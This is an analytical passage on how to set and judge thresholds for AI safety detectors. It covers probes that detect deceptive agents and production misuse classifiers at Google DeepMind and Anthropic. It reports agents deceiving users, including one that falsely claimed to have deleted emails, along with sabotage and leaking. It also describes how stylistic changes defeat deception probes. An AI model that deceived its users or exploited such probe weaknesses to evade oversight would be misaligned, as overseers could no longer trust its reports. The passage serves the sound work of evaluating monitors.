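*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated applications and added pressure, such as a limit on queries. One agent used up its queries without deleting any emails, then told the user it had deleted all the eligible ones. Another language model checked the agents' reports against records of their actions and judged 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs deceptive and none of Claude Opus 5's.

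Zhang and colleagues then replayed transcripts through a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. The probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 other trajectories (complete runs of an agent through a task). The table applies the probe's error rates to 10,000 inputs with a base rate of 1%.

| FPR | TPR | True alarms | False alarms | PPV |
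|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 57 | 198 | 22% |
| 1% | 18.9% | 19 | 99 | 16% |

Lowering the FPR from 2% to 1% halves the false alarms but removes two thirds of the true ones, so the PPV falls. A stricter threshold raises the PPV when the highest scores are the most likely to be true cases, but here 14 of the 37 cases scored between the two thresholds and only seven scored above both. With so few cases, this pattern may be due to chance. If true cases were equally common in both score ranges, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would still occur about 9% of the time.

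The PPVs in the table are only illustrative, because the FPR is per turn and the TPR is per trajectory. An average trajectory has 16 turns. If false alarms were independent across turns, a threshold with an FPR of 1% per turn would flag 15% of honest trajectories, and the PPV per trajectory would be about 1%.

The AUROC suggests that the true PPV is higher. The counts of 37 and 295 imply that the AUROC compares whole trajectories. If so, the area above the ROC curve, 0.021, limits f, the FPR per trajectory at the strict threshold. The TPR is at most 18.9% up to that threshold, so the area is at least 0.811 × f, and f is at most 2.6%. False alarms must then cluster in a few trajectories, and the PPV could be as low as 7% but not 1%. A proper calculation needs both the TPR and the FPR per trajectory. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which tests probes on agents recruited to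 leak information, likewise concludes that a deployed alarm needs a threshold set per episode. When about 5% of its control episodes set off an alarm, the probe caught about a third of leaking episodes before the first leak.

A probe with a low TPR at a strict threshold may still outperform the alternatives. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), with both detectors at an FPR of 1%, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than did a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. For one large Qwen model, the gap was 25 to 28 percentage points.

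### How many controls a threshold needs

With 1,000 controls, a threshold at the 99th percentile depends on the ten highest scores, so another 1,000 prompts from the same source would give a different threshold. The table shows how far the true FPR may be from the target when the controls are independent and come from the right population.

| Controls | Target FPR | Rank of the score used as threshold | 95% range for the true FPR |
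|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10th highest | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100th highest | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Highest | 0.003% to 0.37% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 5th highest | 0.03% to 0.2% |

On a million honest prompts, the range in the first row corresponds to about 5,000 to 17,000 false alarms. As with the Insider Trading prompts, a control set built from a few templates is less informative than its size suggests.

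*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) uses the same method to detect text that a language model has memorised, and works through the case in the last row. The threshold is the fifth-highest of the 5,000 control scores, so four controls score above it, an FPR of 0.08%. Any detector, however bad, would have the same FPR on these controls if its threshold were set this way and no scores were tied, so the figure does not guarantee a similar FPR on new inputs.

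A low FPR is easier to certify by fixing the threshold and then running the detector on fresh controls. Suppose it fires on none of n controls. If its true FPR is x, the probability of that result is

(1 − x)^n

The 95% upper bound is the x at which this probability falls to 5%. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − x) is close to −x when x is small,

n × x ≈ −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, so x ≈ 3 / n

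By the rule of three, a probe that raises no false alarms on 1,000 control prompts probably has an FPR below 0.3%. Certifying an FPR below 0.1% takes about 3,000 controls with no false alarms, or about 4,700 with one. The 295 negative trajectories in AgentDecept would be too few to certify an FPR below about 1% per trajectory even if the probe had fired on none of them.

The bound on the false positive rate applies only to the population from which the control prompts were drawn. If the probe fired on none of 3,000 Alpaca prompts, we would still know little about how often it fires on fiction.

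### Changes of style

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) measured how apparently harmless changes to the input affect deception probes. He trained probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, using factual questions with an instruction to answer either honestly or falsely. On ordinary test questions, the AUROC was at least 0.998 for every size. He then added instructions to write in one of eight styles, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive examples of each style.

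| Gemma 3 size (parameters) | Mean AUROC over eight styles | Worst style | Best style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.652 | Pirate, 0.499 | Formal academic, 0.820 |
| 4 billion | 0.759 | Robotic, 0.542 | Shakespearean, 0.865 |
| 12 billion | 0.609 | Sarcastic, 0.566 | Pirate, 0.672 |
| 27 billion | 0.485 | Robotic, 0.429 | Pirate, 0.544 |

For the largest model, the probes had no useful signal under any style, so moving the threshold would not have helped. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the superficial cues the probes had learned.

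He then retrained probes for two of the models with examples in four styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) and tested them on the other four styles. The mean AUROC was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Sarcasm was still the hardest style, at about 0.93 for both.

In the largest model, most of the recovery in Kumar's probe came with a change in the layer it reads, from 27 to 34. Without any styled training examples, the probe's mean AUROC on the four unseen styles was 0.485 at layer 27 and 0.921 at layer 34. Adding styled examples raised it by another 0.06. These figures support a more modest claim than Kumar's conclusion that the fragility comes from narrow training data. The styled examples may also have helped him choose the layer, which would be a good reason to collect them.

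Style can also make a threshold unreliable by shifting all the scores, which AUROC within each style doesn't measure. If writing like a pirate raised every score by one standard deviation, honest and deceptive answers would still rank as before. But with normally distributed scores, a threshold set for an FPR of 1% on plain prompts would have an FPR of 9% on pirate-style ones. A separate threshold for that style would fix this.

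### Changes in the kind of deception

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the facts, the tokens and the layer. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the facts and the layer each explained under 3%.

The Apollo instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten test sets, ranging from 0.374 to 0.984. The best single replacement raised the mean by 0.032. Choosing the best of 16 specialised probes for each set, such as one trained on instructions about concealment, raised it by 0.108. The 0.108 gain is biased upward because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe on the data used to score it. When they chose a probe on one half of a set and tested it on the other, it came first again in 45% of trials, compared with 6% expected by chance, so part of the advantage is real. Probes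 trained on examples from a test set reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so the activations usually contain enough information to separate a set's two classes.

They recommend matching probes to the kinds of deception that an organisation fears most, possibly using several at once, but each additional probe adds false alarms. Sixteen independent probes, each with an FPR of 1%, would together flag 15% of honest inputs. Many of these probes' scores are strongly correlated, so the actual figure would be lower, but an organisation should still base its thresholds on the combined FPR.

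An AUROC of 0.374 is below chance, so the deceptive answers tended to score lower than the honest ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how training can cause such a reversal. In its game, a model should tell an ally the value of a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. A probe trained to read the true value from conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 with rivals. With allies, the true value and the answer to give are always the same, so the training data cannot determine which of them the probe learns. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000. Jayabahu did not test whether this explains the result of Natarajan and colleagues, but a score with an AUROC well below chance does contain information. No threshold can make the score useful as it stands, because J is negative at almost every threshold.

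### When the labels are uncertain

All of these rates depend on knowing which answers are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. They are most concerned with strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. Identifying it requires knowing what a model believes and what it is trying to do.

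Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex, role-play or a sincere mistake. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. When a test prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a Secret Service agent with a security breach to hide from the President, it wrote a scene with stage directions, which suggests that it treated the prompt as fiction. Prompts can also change what a model believes. After being told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini kept to this under most questioning, so it may have believed the claim.

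Labels can also be wrong for simpler reasons. In one widely used dataset, models answer hazardous-knowledge questions after the user announces a harmful purpose, and a wrong answer counts as a lie, even if the model made an honest mistake. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the answer key, and its results conflicted with the labels of 13% of the "honest" examples and 34% of the "lying" ones, though the checker may also have been wrong. In Kumar's data, 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples contained the correct answer. His probes scored these just as highly as the real falsehoods, so the probes were probably detecting the instruction to deceive.

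Even a small share of errors matters when the target FPR is very low. If a share e of the supposed non-cases are really cases,

measured FPR = (1 − e) × FPR + e × TPR

If 1% of 10,000 answers labelled honest are really deceptive, a detector with a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% and a true positive rate of 90% fires on about 10 of the 9,900 honest answers and 90 of the 100 deceptive ones. The measured FPR is about 1%, ten times the true value, because nine tenths of the apparent false alarms are correct detections.

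Choosing a threshold for an FPR of 0.1% on this control set gives a worse result. The threshold will be the tenth-highest score, and with a good detector nearly all of the ten highest scores will belong to mislabelled deceptive answers. The threshold is then near the top of the range of scores for deceptive answers, so the detector catches only about 10% of real cases. A measured FPR of 0.1% on such a set would be a bad sign, because the detector would be firing on at most a tenth of the mislabelled deceptive answers.

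The threshold depends on the highest-scoring controls, so their labels are the most important to check. For a 1% false positive rate on 1,000 controls, that means reading perhaps twenty transcripts. The reviewer should see them mixed with low-scoring transcripts and without the scores, because otherwise it is tempting to excuse every false alarm as a true detection.

### Proposed ways around the labelling problem

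Smith and colleagues consider several ways to obtain better labels and find them useful but insufficient. One is to detect statements the model believes are false, regardless of why it makes them. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether statements made while role-playing count.

Another way to label responses is to use the model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues think this is sound for current models, which struggle to carry out complex deception without writing down a plan. But this method labels a deceptive response as honest if the reasoning doesn't mention the deception, so it can't show whether a detector would catch such deception. It also favours detectors that read the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues used written reasoning to verify the beliefs of their trained models,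 and a language model that read that reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, far above the probes. They attribute part of that lead to how they selected the examples.

Researchers who train a model to hold a known belief and lie about it must also check that the training changed the belief and not just the answers. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. The evidence was stronger for their own models. One that was trained to believe users had a particular gender acted on that belief in 78% of new situations where gender was relevant.

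Smith and colleagues see more promise in agents, whose actions can contradict what they say, though natural examples have many possible explanations. AgentDecept partly avoids this problem by testing only whether a report misled the user, which can often be checked against the record of actions. That is enough for an operator who wants to catch false reports regardless of intent, but it would not support a claim that a model has no hidden goal.

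The remaining option is to train the detector on simple deception and hope that it generalises to strategic deception. Smith and colleagues accept that this might work. But without confidently labelled cases of strategic deception, nobody can measure the detector's TPR on it at any threshold, and an operator would have little basis for an expensive response to an alarm, such as pausing a deployment.

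## Misuse classifiers in production at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Experts can usually tell from the text of a request whether it is for help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, so misuse is easier to label than deception. Google DeepMind and Anthropic already run misuse classifiers on live traffic, where attacks are rare and harmless users probably trigger most alarms.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes, which use the activations of the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests that would help someone carry out a cyberattack.

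### A threshold from weighted error rates

For each probe, Kramár and colleagues picked the threshold with the lowest weighted average of its error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5. Hard negatives, such as a question about how a famous breach happened, had a weight of 2. But the validation set, on which they made the choice, held only short ordinary prompts and short attacks. The weight of 2 therefore had no effect on the threshold, and the quantity to minimise was proportional to

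50 × FPR + 5 × (1 − TPR)

This sum is lowest where the ROC curve has a slope of 10.

These weights seem to treat a false alarm as ten times worse than a miss. But they apply to rates, and harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks. Putting a slope of 10 into the slope rule from bowel screening gives

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = (1 − p) / (10 × p)

Kramár and colleagues give no base rate p. Under their weights, a miss counts as about 1,000 false alarms if one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and about 10,000 if one in 100,000 is. Anyone who uses the same weights on a service with a different base rate also changes this ratio, probably without noticing.

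An earlier version gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5. That implies a slope of 50, so if one input in 10,000 is an attack, a miss counts as much as about 200 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues dropped this weighting because the probes missed too many attacks. The table compares the two weightings for the probe they selected for further experiments.

| Test prompts | Error | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
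|---|---|---|---|
| Short, ordinary | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Short, hard negatives | False alarm | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Conversations, hard negatives | False alarm | 11.5% | 1.6% |
| Short attacks | Miss | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | Miss | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Attacks disguised by a language model | Miss | 42.5% | 69.6% |

In a million prompts that include 100 short attacks, the probe catches 91 attacks and raises about 7,000 false alarms under the first weighting. Under the second, it catches 83 and raises 2,100. The first weighting therefore raises about 600 more false alarms for each additional attack it catches, which is worthwhile if a missed attack is as bad as 1,000 false alarms but not if it is as bad as 200. The comparison is approximate because Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe 100 times and kept the run with the lowest weighted error, so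 the two sets of results may come from different runs.

### What such an alarm can justify

At one attack in 10,000, the selected probe's PPV is

0.0001 × 0.914 / (0.0001 × 0.914 + 0.9999 × 0.007) = 1.3%

The probe is useful. Its J on these prompts is about 0.91, and a prompt it flags is about 130 times as likely to be an attack as an average prompt. But it still produces about 77 false alarms for every true one, and the stricter threshold raises the PPV only to 3.8%.

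At these rates, suspending an account over one alarm could not be justified. Refusing a single flagged request is worthwhile on average if stopping one attack justifies refusing 77 harmless requests, which may be true for serious attacks but not for minor ones. A closer check by a better classifier is the easiest response to justify, since a harmless user loses at most a little time.

The 1.3% depends on more than the base rate. The ordinary prompts in the validation set were unrelated to coding, while those in the test set were all coding prompts. This is a sensible test of whether a threshold transfers, but the FPR on real traffic depends on the mix of coding and other prompts. The 91% TPR was also measured on plain, short attacks, and people with serious intentions are more likely to disguise theirs.

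### Prompts of 900,000 tokens

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. Kramár and colleagues made long harmless prompts, averaging over 900,000 tokens, by surrounding coding questions with public code. They made long attacks in much the same way, and the validation set included neither kind of prompt.

| How the probe combines token scores | False alarms, short | Misses, short | False alarms, long | Misses, long |
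|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 1.05% | 13.7% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Sum of 20 maxima | 1.1% | 9.5% | 82.1% | 0% |
| Highest average in any ten-token window (selected) | 0.7% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Weighted mean, with long prompts in training | 0.6% | 9.4% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The four probes look fairly similar on short prompts. On long prompts, the probe that uses maxima fires on most harmless ones, and the probe that uses the mean misses nearly every attack.

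The false alarms follow from the token-to-prompt formula used for SAE latents. If e is the chance that one harmless token sets off the alarm, then for 82.1% of 900,000-token prompts to do so,

e = −ln(1 − 0.821) / 900,000 ≈ 1.9 in a million

Two false alarms per million tokens are therefore enough. At the same rate, a 1,000-token prompt would set off the alarm only 0.2% of the time, so tests on short prompts would hardly reveal the problem. To keep the FPR at 1% on the long prompts, the probe could afford only about one false alarm per 90 million tokens. (The estimate is rough, because this probe computes 20 different scores for each token and adds up their maxima, so several moderately high scores can also set it off together.)

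Averaging scores across tokens dilutes a short attack in a long prompt, as it would a brief lie in a long answer. Suppose that, on average, harmless tokens score 2 below the threshold and attack tokens score 10 above it. A 100-token attack in a 900,000-token prompt raises the mean by 12 × 100 / 900,000, or about 0.001, but the mean must rise by 2 to reach the threshold. That would take an attack of 150,000 tokens, a sixth of the prompt.

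The two failures need different remedies. The scores of the probe with 20 maxima still seem to rank long prompts well. Under the other weighting, which led to stricter thresholds, its false alarm rate on long prompts fell from 82.1% to 23.4% while its miss rate rose only from 0% to 0.9%, so J rose from 0.18 to 0.76. But the stricter threshold also nearly doubled the miss rate on short attacks, to 18.3%. A threshold that rises with prompt length, like the age-adjusted cut-off for D-dimer, would probably avoid most of those additional misses.

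Lowering the threshold is unlikely to make the mean score usable. Two harmless codebases can easily differ in their average score by more than 0.001, so a threshold low enough to catch the attack would also flag a large share of harmless prompts. The probe needs another way of combining token scores, such as the selected probe's ten-token windows. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

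### Two thresholds and a second classifier

A language model that reads the whole prompt can check the probe's doubtful cases, but running one on every prompt takes a lot of compute. Kramár and colleagues therefore use a cascade, in which the probe has two thresholds. The system clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and passes the rest to a language model to classify.

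Expected costs show where the two thresholds belong. Let r be the probability that a prompt is an attack, given its probe score. Let B be the cost of a miss, C the cost of a false alarm, and D the cost of asking the language model, whose error rates are TPR₂ and FPR₂. Clearing the prompt costs r × B on average, and flagging it costs (1 − r) × C. Passing it on costs

D + r × (1 − TPR₂) × B + (1 − r) × FPR₂ × C

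Setting this equal to the cost of clearing gives the lower limit for r, and setting it equal to the cost of flagging gives the upper one:

lower limit = (D + FPR₂ × C) / (TPR₂ × B + FPR₂ × C)

upper limit = ((1 − FPR₂) × C − D) / ((1 − FPR₂) × C + (1 − TPR₂) × B)

When Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, it caught 91.4% of short attacks and wrongly flagged 0.3% of short ordinary prompts. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and asking Flash is a hundredth as bad as a false alarm, the system should clear prompts whose probability of being an attack is below about 1 in 70,000, flag those above 1.1%, and ask Flash about the rest. If it used a single threshold instead of asking Flash, that threshold would be 0.1%.

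An upper limit of 1.1% means flagging some prompts that are almost certainly harmless. The limit is so low because Flash misses 9% of attacks, and misses do a lot of harm in this example. If a flag led to something ten times as bad for a harmless user, the upper limit would rise to about 10%.

Kramár and colleagues found their thresholds by search. They started by sending every prompt to the language model, then moved prompts back to the probe from both ends of the score range, beginning with those that added least to the weighted error. The best cascade of the selected probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than either alone, though the error bars are wide. They report sending 8% of prompts to Flash in one place and about 3% in another. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, which implies sending about 2% of prompts to Flash, since the probe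 costs almost nothing to run.

A language model that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, but changing its instructions has a similar effect. Kramár and colleagues tried nine versions of the instructions for the Gemini models. Each traded false alarms for misses, and none had lower rates of both than the original.

### From 44% refused to 0.05%

Anthropic's classifiers protect against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained them on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

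An early prototype of Anthropic's classifiers refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. If one conversation in 10,000 was truly harmful, at most 0.02% of the refused conversations were harmful. The high refusal rate was partly due to the threshold, because Sharma and colleagues had deliberately put robustness first. After they changed the thresholds, the constitution and the training data, the new classifiers refused about 1.7% of traffic and also let through fewer of the attacks that testers had devised against the prototype. Moving a threshold can't reduce both false alarms and misses, so the scores must have improved too, although the testers had not designed their attacks for the new version.

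For a later version covering only chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues set limits on false alarms instead of using weights. They searched for the pair of thresholds, one for users' inputs and one for the model's outputs, that caught the most attacks within these limits. For example, refusals of multi-turn conversations in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

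Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced this with a two-stage system. A probe reads the model's activations throughout every exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5, also reads the exchange. The system then refuses or allows the exchange based on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. To compare designs during development, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat and measured how many attacks got through.

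In December 2025, Anthropic ran its misuse classifier system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of exchanges for further checking, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. Anthropic compares this with the 0.38% rate of the 2025 classifiers, but its rebuilt version of the older design is a fairer comparison.

| System | Refused in production | Serious failures found | Test queries |
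|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (older design) | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier reading whole exchanges | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two stages, small language model first | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Two stages, probe first | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

On these figures, the final system refuses about a third fewer queries than the older design, but more than the two systems before it. Its main advantage is that it uses about a fortieth of the single classifier's computation. It also has the lowest rate of serious failures, which are attacks that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. That rate is weak evidence, though, because it rests on one failure in 198,000 queries. At the older design's rate, that many queries would produce 3.7 failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

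The older design and the single classifier both had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic, respectively. Refusal rates on WildChat therefore somewhat overestimated those on Anthropic's traffic.

### When both stages make the same mistake

Nobody has published the base rate, but the refusal rate still sets an upper limit on the PPV. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, then at most 0.18% of the exchanges that the probe sends to the second stage are harmful, compared with at most 20% of refused exchanges. The second stage can therefore justify a stronger response than the probe could alone.

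How much it really adds depends on whether the two stages make the same mistakes. Suppose a system flags an input only if two detectors both fire, and their errors are independent given the true label. Then

TPR = TPR₁ × TPR₂ and FPR = FPR₁ × FPR₂

so the positive likelihood ratios multiply as well:

odds after both alarms = odds before × (TPR₁ / FPR₁) × (TPR₂ / FPR₂)

Anthropic has not published the error rates needed to calculate the positive predictive value (PPV) when two detectors both flag an input, so this example uses the Gemini figures. The selected probe has a likelihood ratio of about 130, and Flash has a likelihood ratio of about 305. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the odds that an input flagged by both is an attack are about 4 to 1, a PPV of 80%.

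That figure is probably far too high. A harmless prompt that sets off the probe is likely to resemble an attack, and Flash's FPR is 14% on short hard negatives, compared with 0.3% on ordinary prompts. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes such dependence with a number ρ between 0 and 1, which is how often the second detector simply repeats the first one's mistake. In a simple version, the second detector copies the first with probability ρ and otherwise judges independently, so its likelihood ratio becomes

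(ρ + (1 − ρ) × TPR₂) / (ρ + (1 − ρ) × FPR₂)

| ρ | True alarms per million prompts | False alarms per million prompts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 21 | 80% |
| 0.01 | 84 | 91 | 48% |
| 0.05 | 84 | 370 | 18% |
| 0.14 | 85 | 998 | 8% |
| 1 | 91 | 6,999 | 1.3% |

If the second detector copies just one in a hundred of the first detector's decisions, the PPV falls from 80% to 48%. If it copies 14% of them (ρ = 0.14), its FPR on the inputs it receives is about 14%, as Flash's would be if the probe passed on only hard negatives. If it copies all of them (ρ = 1), it adds nothing, which is nearly what happens when a cascade prompts the same model twice, according to *Agentic Security*. A team should therefore measure the second detector's FPR on harmless inputs that the first has already flagged, not on a random sample.

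Anthropic's refusal rates also suggest that a cascade's stages make correlated errors. The cascade that began with a small language model passed about 10% of traffic to its second stage, yet it refused 0.036% of traffic, almost the same as the single classifier's 0.038%. If the stages had made independent errors, screening out 90% of traffic should have removed most false alarms. Either nearly all refusals were correct, which seems unlikely, or the first stage passed on most of the harmless exchanges that the second would refuse. The comparison isn't exact, because the two systems used different versions of Haiku, but the cascade seems to have reduced computation without reducing false alarms.

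The probe may do better as a first stage, since it works from activations instead of reading the text separately. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than another language model's did. They measured this on attempted attacks, so the result is mainly about missed attacks. It doesn't show whether the probe and the classifier raise false alarms on the same harmless exchanges.

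### Harmless chemistry questions

Few chatbot users ask about chemistry, so the average refusal rate can be low even when the rate for chemists is very high. Sharma and colleagues ran their 2025 classifiers on several sets of harmless material.

| Material | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% (increase in refusals) |
| WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4% (beyond the model's own refusals) |
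| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions | 1.5% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions | 26% |

If one conversation in a thousand involved chemistry as hard as GPQA, the sample of 5,000 would contain about five of them, and an FPR of 26% on those would add 0.026 percentage points to the average. The sampling error on the 0.38% average is several times larger, so the average would look the same if the classifiers never blocked these users.

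Raising the threshold for chemistry requests would reduce false alarms but miss more requests about chemical weapons. The base rate of misuse is presumably higher among chemistry requests than elsewhere, which is a reason to lower the threshold. A classifier that scored these requests more accurately would avoid this conflict. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally had lower FPRs on both question sets while catching the same share of attacks, so the small classifier's limited ability to tell harmful chemistry from harmless chemistry seems to cause much of the problem. Replacing the classifier with a probe may not help, because Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

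### Classifiers on later Claude models

The same gap between the average and a subgroup appeared with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with classifiers on every request. Tech Jack Solutions reports that, by Anthropic's early figures, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, they intervened on 100% of the ProgramBench benchmark. The overall average would have been a poor guide for users whose work resembled that benchmark.

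The usual intervention is mild. Anthropic says on its help page that most users whose requests are blocked may get an answer from its next-most-capable model instead. This suits an alarm with a low PPV, because a harmless user still gets a reasonably good answer. If one session in 10,000 is an attack and the classifiers intervene in 5% of all sessions, at most 0.2% of interventions are correct.

Anthropic then reduced the interventions for Claude Opus 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi relays the company's claim that the classifiers trigger 85% less often, and notes that the rate on the FrontierBench benchmark fell from 42% to 5%. A higher threshold or better scores could produce such a fall, but Anthropic had also changed what it wanted to block. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Anthropic permits searches for vulnerabilities in source code with Opus 5 but still blocks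 searches in compiled programs. Some requests that used to count as true cases therefore no longer do.

Anthropic again accepted more false alarms with Claude Fable 5.1. In the model's system card, which documents its testing and safeguards, Anthropic explains that it chose a wider safety margin because of the model's stronger cyber skills. It expects fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but more interventions than with Opus 5. It defines a false positive as a use that the classifier is not intended to block. If the rule covers all searches of compiled programs for vulnerabilities, blocking a researcher who has a good reason for such a search therefore counts as a true positive. A falling false positive rate need not mean that fewer harmless users are blocked.

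## A worked example: resetting a classifier tested on an unrepresentative prompt set

Google DeepMind and Anthropic could test their classifiers on large sets of harmless prompts, but many developers start with much less test data. In this invented example, a company that runs a chatbot wants to detect flattery, meaning replies that praise a user's work more than it deserves. Its probe scores each reply from 0 to 1 and fires above 0.2. To test the probe, an engineer writes 500 prompts that invite flattery, such as a weak poem with a request for an opinion. The chatbot flatters the user in 450 of its replies.

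| | Flattery | No flattery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe fires | 446 | 34 | 480 |
| Probe stays silent | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The PPV is 446 / 480, or 93%, and the TPR is 99%. But the FPR is 34 / 50, or 68%. From reading some conversations, the company guesses that about 1% of replies in its traffic are flattering. If the TPR and FPR were the same there, the PPV would be

0.01 × 0.991 / (0.01 × 0.991 + 0.99 × 0.68) = 1.5%

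### Comparing the scores

The probe fires on 96% of the test replies partly because 90% of them are flattering. But it also fires on most of the replies that aren't flattering, so the company looks at the scores.

| Score | Flattery | No flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 14 | 26 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 72 | 5 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 90 | 2 |
| Above 0.9 | 270 | 1 |

The scores are informative, but the threshold is too low. The AUROC is about 0.95, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.91 to 0.98 given only 50 replies without flattery. At a threshold of 0.8, the probe would still catch 80% of the flattery but fire on only three of those 50 replies, which would raise Youden's J from 0.31 to 0.74.

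Every prompt in this test set asks for an opinion on the user's work. This makes the set good for checking that the probe does more than recognise such requests, since a probe that did only that would have scored cases and non-cases alike. But because the set contains no other kind of prompt, it doesn't show how the probe scores an answer to a coding question.

### Correcting for the base rate alone

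The company next runs the probe on a million past replies that nobody has labelled. It fires on 40% of them. Rogan and Gladen showed in 1978 how to estimate a base rate from such a figure, by solving the formula for the firing rate f:

base rate = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With the test set's rates, this gives a base rate of (0.40 − 0.68) / 0.31, or −90%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that an estimate below 0 or above 1 means the assumed TPR and FPR could not have produced the observed firing rate at any base rate. Sampling error in the 50 non-cases doesn't explain the negative estimate, because even an FPR of 54%, the bottom of its 95% interval, gives one below 0. The FPR must be lower in traffic than in the test set, which is a spectrum shift.

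An estimate between 0 and 1 can also be badly wrong. The denominator is J, so when J is small, small errors in the other figures become large ones. If the TPR and FPR are known exactly, the standard error for n inputs is

√(f × (1 − f) / n) / J

and uncertainty about the two rates adds to it. At a J of 0.31, an error of one point in the FPR moves the estimate by about three points. Edwards and colleagues give a real example in which J is high and the estimate is still poor. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 tested positive for HIV, or 5.3%. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the FPR, which rests on one false positive among 32 uninfected women in another study. With no false positives the estimate would have been 5.7%, and with two it would have been negative.

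Another correction adjusts each score. Suppose the probe's score is a probability r, fitted on data with base rate p. For a target population with base rate p′, Bayes' theorem gives

adjusted probability = r × (p′ / p) / [r × (p′ / p) + (1 − r) × (1 − p′) / (1 − p)]

A reply with a probability of 99% on the test set, where p is 90%, has an adjusted probability of only 10% when p′ is 1%.

If p′ is unknown, *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a method for estimating it from unlabelled inputs. The method starts with the old base rate, adjusts every probability, uses their average as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate settles. Saerens et al. trained a neural network on artificial data with a base rate of 50% and applied it to data with a base rate of 10%. Their method estimated 14.7%, while the older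 method, which for two classes is the Rogan-Gladen formula, estimated 18.1%, perhaps because it used error rates from the network's own training data. Adjusting the probabilities raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% they got with the true base rate. An overestimate of about five points did little harm there, but it would be serious for a company whose true rate is 1%.

Both corrections assume that only the base rate has changed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) states this assumption formally and suggests a way to check it. The check reweights the labelled test inputs to the estimated base rate and compares their features with those of the unlabelled traffic. If the features still differ by more than sampling error, something other than the base rate has changed.

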